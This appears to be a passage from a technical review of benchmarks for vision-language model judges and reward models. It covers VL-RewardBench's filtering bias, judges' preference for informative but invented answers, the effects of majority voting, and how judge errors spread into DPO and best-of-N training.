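The paper's abstract gives another figure for GPT-4o, 65.4%. The project page, *VLRewardBench* (2025), shows both 65.4% and 62.4% without explaining the difference. Most of the difference comes from the choice of measure, since 62.4% is the macro average and 65.4% is close to the overall accuracy of 65.8%. The remaining gap between 65.4% and 65.8% has no stated cause. Weighting GPT-4o's three category scores by number of pairs gives 65.6%, which matches neither, so the abstract and the table may come from slightly different runs or sets of pairs. *Rationale Matters* (2026), for instance, counts 1,247 pairs in the test instead of 1,250.

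### What the filter does to the scores

Most of the open models score well below random guessing, although Li and colleagues describe them, including Qwen2-VL-72B, as struggling to beat it. Qwen2-VL-7B chose the better answer in 19.1% of hallucination pairs, whereas a model that could not tell the answers apart would score about 50%. Reversing all of Qwen2-VL-7B's verdicts on these pairs would have made them right 80.9% of the time.

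These scores are low because of how Li and colleagues chose the pairs. Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four models in the filter, so it had already got every general and hallucination pair wrong once. It scored above zero on the second attempt because its verdicts vary from run to run. Models outside the filter also fell below 50%, because they make many of the same mistakes. The more a judge's mistakes resemble those of the four small models, the more the filter lowers its score. If the mistakes were unrelated, the filter would leave the judge's accuracy unchanged.

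The pairs in the reasoning category did not go through the filter, so they provide a rough check on this explanation. None of the 16 judges scored below 50% on them.

Li and colleagues made a more direct check in an appendix to the first version of the paper. They drew two random samples of pairs from the same five source datasets, without the filter, and ran six of the judges on them. One sample took equal numbers from each dataset, and the other matched the proportions in VL-RewardBench. The column for filtered pairs leaves out the reasoning category.

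| Judge | Unfiltered, equal shares | Unfiltered, same proportions | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.5% | 95.2% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 95.3% | 96.0% | 53.7% |
| InternVL2-8B | 70.2% | 67.3% | 38.3% |
| Molmo-7B | 59.6% | 62.8% | 31.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 66.1% | 66.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 68.6% | 66.5% | 25.3% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the worse answer in about 5% of unfiltered pairs but in more than a third of filtered pairs. VL-RewardBench showed that the leading models of late 2024 often failed on pairs that several small models had also failed. People cited the benchmark to call the leading models weak judges, but its scores do not mean that these models got a third of ordinary comparisons wrong.

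The Gemini scores on unfiltered pairs look surprisingly high. The sample drew equally from five datasets, including WildVision, where GPT-4o agreed with people on 73.4% of the pairs without ties in Xiong and colleagues' test. A judge that did equally well on WildVision and made no mistakes on the other four datasets would score 94.7%, slightly less than either Gemini model. The random pairs may have been easier than usual, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but a fall of more than 30 points is too large for easier pairs alone to explain.

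When every strong judge scores about 95%, a test cannot show which one is better, so Li and colleagues had good reason to want hard pairs. The two Gemini models were less than a point apart on the unfiltered pairs and 7.9 points apart on the filtered ones. Li and colleagues selected pairs using mistakes shared by several small models because they expected a test built from the mistakes of the best models at the time to go out of date quickly and to capture the quirks of particular models. They argued that shared mistakes point to limits that VLMs have in common. The Gemini models' large drop on the filtered pairs supports that argument, because they come from a different developer than any model in the filter.

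The filter is less fair to small models. InternVL2-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B scored within two points of each other on both unfiltered samples but 13 points apart on the filtered pairs. The filter used Qwen2-VL-7B's errors, but not InternVL2-8B's, to help select those pairs, so part of the gap probably reflects the selection rather than a difference in skill.

### A test without the filter

In February 2025, researchers at Meta released *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a larger test with 5,211 pairs covering general questions, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short questions about images. They did not choose pairs based on which ones judges got wrong. They ran the commercial judges in December 2024, so the scores cover nearly the same generation of models as VL-RewardBench.

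For general questions, two randomly chosen VLMs answered each prompt, and three annotators decided whether each answer was correct and which was better. For knowledge and mathematics, one VLM answered each question ten times. Yasunaga and colleagues dropped a fifth of the questions because the ten answers were all right or all wrong. For the rest, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, so both came from the same model and had a similar style. Experts in each subject, paid $250 an hour, then checked the reasoning behind the correct answers, and about 40% of the remaining examples failed.

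Experts labelled only the general, knowledge and mathematics pairs, which make up 46% of the test, although Yasunaga and colleagues call the test expert-annotated. The other labels came from existing datasets. For short questions about images, for example, the better answer is the one in the answer key and the worse one is a wrong option.

| Judge | Overall | General correctness | Knowledge | Coding | Bias | Toxicity | Short image questions |
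|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.0% | 62.6% | 73.9% | 65.1% | 76.8% | 60.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.0% | 63.5% | 66.3% | 55.5% | 94.5% | 58.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 62.6% | 72.0% | 62.1% | 74.8% | 58.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 62.4% | 60.0% | 61.2% | 53.1% | 52.0% | 51.8% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 52.4% | 57.8% | 55.5% | 51.7% | 20.9% | 50.4% | 55.8% |

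The best models got 28% of these pairs wrong, even though the pairs had not been filtered for ones that judges fail on. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 95% on unfiltered pairs from the VL-RewardBench sources is therefore not a general measure of its accuracy as a judge either. Accuracy depends heavily on what a judge compares. Here, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87.2% on short questions about images but 63.5% on the correctness of long general answers. Model rankings also differ between the benchmarks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first here but almost nine points behind Gemini 1.5 Pro on VL-RewardBench's macro average.

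Each toxicity pair consists of a "yes" and a "no" answer to the question of whether a meme is mean. All eight judges scored between 50.0% and 60.6% on these pairs, close to chance. Yasunaga and colleagues could not release the 500 toxicity pairs because of the licence on the memes, so the public version has 4,711 pairs. Without the toxicity pairs, the 2024 scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rise to about 73%, which matters when comparing them with later results.

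Each bias pair shows a photograph of a person and asks something like whether the person is rich or poor. The better answer is always "unclear", because appearance cannot settle the question, so a judge that always picks "unclear" would get every pair right without looking at the image. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) left the safety category out of its own evaluation for this reason. A judge's preference for longer or shorter answers can also determine its score. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a scorer that relied on length and style got only 22.4% of the bias pairs right.

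All 508 pairs measure the same preference. They still detect a real fault, since a judge that prefers "poor" to "unclear" would pass that bias on to any model it trained. Without the whole safety category, the 2024 scores would be 72.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-4o and 70.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which would move Gemini from joint first to third. Llama-3.2-11B would rise from 52.4% to 56.4%.

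### General-purpose models in 2026

General-purpose models have improved on both tests without special training as judges. *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 66.5% on VL-RewardBench, and *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on both tests. The figures for Multimodal RewardBench 2 come from Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), who built it as a successor to Multimodal RewardBench.

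| Model | VL-RewardBench (macro average) | Multimodal RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.4% | 71.5% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.5% | 72.0% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.5% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.6% | 78.2% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 76.3% |

The best general-purpose score has risen by eight points on VL-RewardBench and by about ten on Multimodal RewardBench, or about nine if the newer scores leave out toxicity. Small open models have gained far more. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 28.3% on VL-RewardBench, while Chen and colleagues measured the newer Qwen3-VL-8B at 63.9%, near GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 65.8%. Some of that gain may come from exposure to test questions during training. Chen and colleagues found VL-RewardBench questions in public training datasets for judges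 and removed them before training their own models.

Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating an image from text, editing an image, writing text interleaved with images, and reasoning about images. Only the reasoning task resembles the earlier tests. The answers came from newer and stronger models, which partly explains why GPT-4o scores lower on this benchmark than on the original.

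Hu and colleagues also filtered the pairs for the three generation tasks, but their method differed considerably from VL-RewardBench's. Nine models judged each pair in both orders, giving 18 verdicts, and the pair was dropped if at least 90% of them agreed. This happened before people had labelled anything, so the filter removed pairs that almost all the models got wrong as well as pairs that almost all got right. It makes the test harder by removing obvious cases, but it does not single out pairs that models get wrong. Three annotators then rated each remaining pair, and Hu and colleagues removed those on which the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference.

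Each judge received every pair in both orders, and each verdict counted separately, so a judge that always picked the same position would score 50%. GPT-5 scored between 70.2% and 74.4% on the four tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro between 74.4% and 79.5%. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) summarizes the two models' results as 70–76%, slightly below the 77.0% of its own specially trained judge. Hu and colleagues put human accuracy above 90%, but this comparison somewhat favors people because the test keeps only pairs on which the annotators largely agreed. On the reasoning task, GPT-4o scored 51.9%, close to guessing, and Hu and colleagues concluded that it was no longer suitable for evaluating leading models.

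Judges still score much lower on harder pairs. Chen and colleagues built M-JudgeBench, a test of 3,712 pairs, mostly drawn from strong models' answers to difficult reasoning questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.8% on it, GPT-5 56.6% with its thinking mode on, and GPT-4o 49.6%. In one part of the test, the better answer gives only the correct result and the worse one is a long, wrong argument from a strong model. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 23.3% of those pairs and GPT-5 in 20.6%. Chen and colleagues told these judges to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, so the scores may understate how well the models judge when they work through a problem first.

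## Where judges go wrong and what this does to training

### Perception errors and the filter

When annotators checked the general and hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, they also recorded what was wrong with the worse answer. Of the 895 worse answers they tagged, 531 mentioned something absent from the image; 184 misread text, a position, a scene or a face; 69 gave a wrong attribute, such as a colour; and 60 gave a wrong count. Li and colleagues then calculated how often judges chose the worse answer for each type of error, treating the reasoning pairs as one more type.

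They report error rates above 67% for absent objects and misrecognition, against an average of 41.8% for reasoning, and conclude that basic perception limits judges more than reasoning does. The 67% cannot hold for every judge. GPT-4o made about 336 mistakes on the general and hallucination pairs combined, but a 67% error rate on the 531 pairs with absent objects would alone mean about 356. The figure does fit GPT-4o-mini, which erred on 67.9% of those pairs.

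The comparison is also confounded because the perception pairs were filtered to keep only those that four small models had got wrong, while the reasoning pairs were not. Results on unfiltered samples suggest that the filter produced the ranking, although this is an inference from the published figures that Li and colleagues do not draw. Qwen2-VL-7B chose the worse answer on 33.5% of random pairs from the same sources, compared with 48.9% of the reasoning pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on 4.8% and 35.8%. All six judges that Li and colleagues ran on the random pairs did worse on the reasoning pairs, the reverse of the published order.

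That reversed order is also uncertain, because the reasoning pairs come from question sets chosen to be challenging, while the random pairs include many easy ones. The gap may reflect difficulty rather than the ability being tested, so the benchmark cannot show which ability limits judges more.

The same confound affects Li and colleagues' claim that scale helps perception most. Counting errors fell from 74.1% with Qwen2-VL-7B to 55.9% with Qwen2-VL-72B, while reasoning errors fell by only 6 points on average as models grew. But the filter included the 7B model and not the 72B model, so it inflated the 7B model's error rate and made the improvement in counting look larger.

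### Judges that follow the wording

A judge can also read an image correctly and still ignore it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having VLMs judge the same pairs of answers with and without the image. It split the pairs by informativeness, meaning how much an answer adds to a minimal reply through explanations, facts or examples. GPT-4o, given only the text, decided which answer was more informative, and people agreed with its choice on 91% and 94% of pairs in two samples of 100. The table gives results on the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs.

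| Judge | With image | Without image | Better answer is more informative | Better answer is less informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 79.9% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 82.2% | 29.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4% | 65.5% | 80.4% | 33.3% |

Giving any of these judges the image raised its score by less than three points, and on VL-RewardBench the gain was between 1.9 and 4.0 points. When the better answer was the less informative one, GPT-4o chose it about a quarter of the time. Such pairs make up only 32% of the test, so GPT-4o's overall accuracy hides how often it fails on them. If they made up half, its overall accuracy would be about 56%.

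In one pair, the question is what a park is called. One answer correctly states that the image does not show the name, and the other invents a name and claims it is carved on a bench. The judge preferred the invented name, but when Zou and colleagues asked the same model directly, it answered that the image gave no name. Park and colleagues found the same pattern in about half of their judge's errors.

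Length explains part of the effect. When Zou and colleagues padded the shorter answers with repetition until the two in each pair were within five words of each other, GPT-4o's gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 59.0 to 44.6 points. Some gap is also reasonable, because the more informative answer is better in 68% of the pairs, so a judge that is uncertain about the image is right to lean towards it. But this does not justify choosing a claim that the judge itself would reject.

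Zou and colleagues' remedy, BIRCH, needs no training. The judge corrects both answers against the image, merges them into one reference text, and compares the original answers with that text. With BIRCH, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 61.1% to 67.0% on VL-RewardBench. On pairs where the better answer was less informative, it rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still below chance. When the judge wrote its own reference answer without looking at the candidates, accuracy fell slightly because it rejected true details that its reference had left out. BIRCH roughly doubles the time per judgment. Zou and colleagues also corrected wrong labels in both benchmarks before testing, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the original ones.

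MJ1, the judge that Kumar and colleagues built, takes a similar approach. Its prompt makes the model work in five steps:

1. Describe what each image shows.
2. List the claims that each answer makes.
3. Check each claim against the descriptions.
4. Compare the answers on criteria set for the task.
5. Give each answer a different score from 1 to 10.

The order matters because a VLM attends less to the image as it writes more text, according to earlier studies that Kumar and colleagues cite. An ordinary judge gives its score at the end, when it attends to the image least. With an untrained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and 500 pairs per task, the prompt raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning about images. With so few pairs, the gain on reasoning could be due to chance.

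Kumar and colleagues also replaced the images with blank squares, and accuracy fell close to chance. Removing images had only a tiny effect in Zou and colleagues' test, but the two results are consistent. In image editing the answers are themselves images, so a judge without them has almost nothing to compare. The drop in accuracy shows that the judge needed the images for these tasks, but it is little evidence of how well the judge used them.

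### Why more votes can make a judge worse

Another easy remedy is to ask a judge several times and take the majority verdict. Li and colleagues found that this raised GPT-4o's macro average on VL-RewardBench from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven, but barely changed GPT-4o-mini's score. Going from one vote to five lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's score by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B's by 2.6.

Simple probability explains why the direction can differ. If each vote is right with probability p, and the votes are independent, a majority of five is right with probability

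10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

When p is 0.6, this gives 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68. When p is 0.4, it gives 0.32. Voting strengthens whichever verdict the judge gives more often, so it raises accuracy on pairs the judge usually gets right and lowers it on pairs the judge usually gets wrong.

Seven votes raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 60.3% to only 62.7%. With independent votes, it would have reached about 72%. A judge's votes are far from independent because the same model reads the same image each time, and a judge that always gets the same 60% of pairs right gains nothing from voting.

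The losses from voting also depend on the benchmark. Qwen2-VL-72B and Molmo-72B had macro averages of 43.0% and 43.7% with five votes, and both scored above 50% on the unfiltered reasoning pairs. The filter probably pushed them below 50% on the rest, and voting hurts a judge that is wrong more often than right. On ordinary pairs, where even the small models were right about two times in three, voting would more likely help a little or do nothing.

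### How a judge's errors reach the model

In best-of-N sampling, the user receives the answer the judge picks. Li and colleagues had LLaVA-OneVision-7B write eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, and six judges each picked one. With GPT-4o as judge, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Across the six judges, the correlation between the gain in accuracy and the judge's VL-RewardBench score was 0.914, or 0.946 when Qwen2-VL-7B wrote the answers.

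Six judges are too few for a precise estimate, and a rough 95% interval around 0.914 runs from 0.40 to 0.99. The two measures also overlap, because MMMU-Pro supplied questions for the benchmark's reasoning pairs. A strong VLM can often solve the question itself and pick the answer that matches its own, but this doesn't work when a user wants a description with no single right answer. The experiment shows that better judges select better answers to exam questions. It does not test training, because best-of-N leaves the model unchanged.

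In training, the judge's choices become labels. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 preference pairs, of which 100 are hard:

| Pairs | Number | Judge's accuracy | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 95% | 45 |
| Hard | 100 | 40% | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 89.5% | 105 |

Overall accuracy is 89.5%, but the hard pairs, a tenth of the data, contain more than half of the wrong labels. How these errors affect the model depends on whether they have something in common.

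Suppose the better answer in every hard pair is plain and accurate, and the worse one adds an invented object. Sixty labels then reward the invention and 40 penalise it. If each label moves the model by the same amount, the hard pairs push it towards inventing objects by a net 20 labels. If the same 105 errors had been spread randomly across all 1,000 pairs, only about 10 of the hard pairs would be mislabelled, and the net push would be about 80 labels towards accuracy. Consistent errors can therefore reverse the training rather than just slow it down, as random errors do. The easy pairs may offset the damage, but only if they also penalise invented objects.

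DPO can amplify labelling errors because it gives the most weight to pairs where the model's ranking contradicts the label. As the model comes to favour accurate answers, labels that reward made-up details affect training more than correct labels do.

Best-of-N also amplifies a judge's consistent errors. If 5% of a model's answers contain an impressive but invented detail, the chance that at least one of eight answers contains one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. A judge that always prefers such answers would therefore raise the share of users who receive one from 5% to 34%, while a judge that chose at random would leave it at 5%.

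In the VLFeedback experiments, training Qwen-VL-Chat on labels that always favoured the longest answer left it worse at perception than before, even though the labels were consistent.

### Better judges and better reward models

Li and colleagues tested LLaVA-Critic-7B on VL-RewardBench to see whether critic training helps on hard pairs. It scored 52.9% when it rated answers one at a time (pointwise) and 47.4% when it compared them directly (pairwise), gains of 14.7 and 9.2 points over the model it started from. Pointwise judging was 9.1 points better on hallucination, while pairwise judging reached 60.0% on reasoning. These figures cover only the pairs for which a program could extract the pointwise scores.

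The gains look larger than they are. The untrained model scored 38.2% on these pairs, and a version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B was one of the four models used to filter them. Random guessing would have scored 11.8 points higher. Critic training may have removed the model's old mistakes on these pairs without adding much skill. The 8.2-point gain on the unfiltered WildVision pairs is better evidence of a real improvement, because the untrained model was already above chance there.

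Developers released many stronger reward models from 2025 onwards. IXC-2.5-Reward and Skywork-VL Reward are scalar models. UnifiedReward is a judge, and its Think version reasons at length before giving a verdict. MM-RLHF-Reward writes a critique and then outputs a number. *Learning What Matters* added VL-MDR, which rates an answer on 21 qualities, such as object counting or harmful content, and combines the ratings for the three that matter most for the question. The paper also compared how these models affect training by using each one's labels to train LLaVA-OneVision-7B with DPO.

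| Source of the labels | VL-RewardBench (macro average) | WildVision-Bench after DPO | LLaVA-Wilder after DPO | MMHal-Bench after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 54.9 | 67.8 | 3.2 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 44.0% | 67.3 | 71.6 | 3.9 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 51.0% | 67.1 | 76.2 | 4.1 |
| UnifiedReward | 66.6% | 67.8 | 75.0 | 4.0 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 68.6% | 67.9 | 77.0 | 4.1 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 68.8% | 68.2 | 77.6 | 4.2 |
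| UnifiedReward-Think | 71.8% | 68.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| VL-MDR | 71.8% | 68.3 | 77.9 | 4.2 |

All seven reward models improved the trained model, and the better judges tended to produce slightly better models. VL-MDR beat MM-RLHF-Reward by 21 points on VL-RewardBench, but the model trained on its labels scored only 1.2 points higher on WildVision-Bench and 1.7 on LLaVA-Wilder. Most of the training pairs were probably easy enough for any of these reward models to label correctly. GPT models grade all three tests, so the gains have the same circularity as LLaVA-Critic's.

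LLaVA-Critic's row may be misleading. Its results after DPO match those Xiong and colleagues had already published, so they probably come from the original training runs, not the new set-up. Its 44.0% also conflicts with the three category scores in the same table, which average 50.7%.

The high VL-RewardBench scores may partly reflect training on data from the same sources as the benchmark. VL-MDR's training set includes pairs from VLFeedback, WildVision, RLHF-V and RLAIF-V, four of the five datasets behind the benchmark's general and hallucination pairs. VL-MDR's design also helped. The full design scored 70.0%, compared with 60.9% for a single-rating version trained on the same 200,000 examples.

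Other developers trained judges by reinforcement learning. The judge writes out its reasoning and a verdict, and is rewarded when the verdict matches the human label. For MJ1, Kumar and colleagues added a second reward for consistency. They swapped the two answers, kept the judge's observations, and had it write the comparison and scores again. The judge earned this reward only if it still preferred the same answer. Before this, it had picked the first answer about twice as often as the second, and afterwards it picked them nearly equally often. Training raised the model's accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 from 58.5% to 77.0%. Kumar and colleagues did not use MJ1 to train another model, so this is only a benchmark result.

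Reinforcement learning may also help a judge cope with unfamiliar tasks. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained judges to give yes-or-no verdicts on single images, such as whether an image was safe. They then asked the judges to choose the safer of two images. The untrained model scored 73.1 out of 100, a judge fine-tuned on example verdicts scored 49.4, and one trained by reinforcement learning scored 82.2. Wu and colleagues measured only how well the models judged, and they used generated images.

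Training a judge by reinforcement learning does not guarantee such flexibility. *You Only Judge Once* lists R1-Reward, a 2025 judge trained this way, at 71.4% on VL-RewardBench. R1-Reward picked the best of four answers 58.8% of the time when it compared them two at a time, but only 40.0% of the time when it saw all four together. LLaVA-Critic, which learned from example verdicts, did about equally well both ways. LLaVA-Critic-R1, also from 2025, adds explicit reasoning to LLaVA-Critic's approach. The DPO comparison in *Learning What Matters* did not include R1-Reward or LLaVA-Critic-R1, so it doesn't show how well either works for training other models.

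*You Only Judge Once* reports one of the clearest improvements in a trained model. Its reward model reads all the candidate answers together and outputs a number for each, so it can compare them without writing any text. Training lowers this loss:

loss = −log( exp(r(best)) / sum of exp(r) over all the answers )

With two answers, this equals the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward model, built on the open 4-billion-parameter VLM Molmo2-4B, scored 82.2% on VL-RewardBench, about ten points above VL-MDR. A version trained on only 73,000 of the 436,000 examples scored 62.1%, about ten points below VL-MDR.

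The researchers then used reward models to train Molmo2-4B by reinforcement learning, with four answers to each of 50,000 prompts. With the new reward model, its WildVision-Bench score rose from 54.6 to 60.2 and its MMHal-Bench score from 3.98 to 4.25. A scalar model that rated each answer separately raised them only to 55.8 and 4.17, even with the best of several settings. GPT-4 also graded these two tests, which use open-ended answers. On 24 tests with multiple-choice or short answers, the model trained with the new reward model kept roughly the scores it had before.
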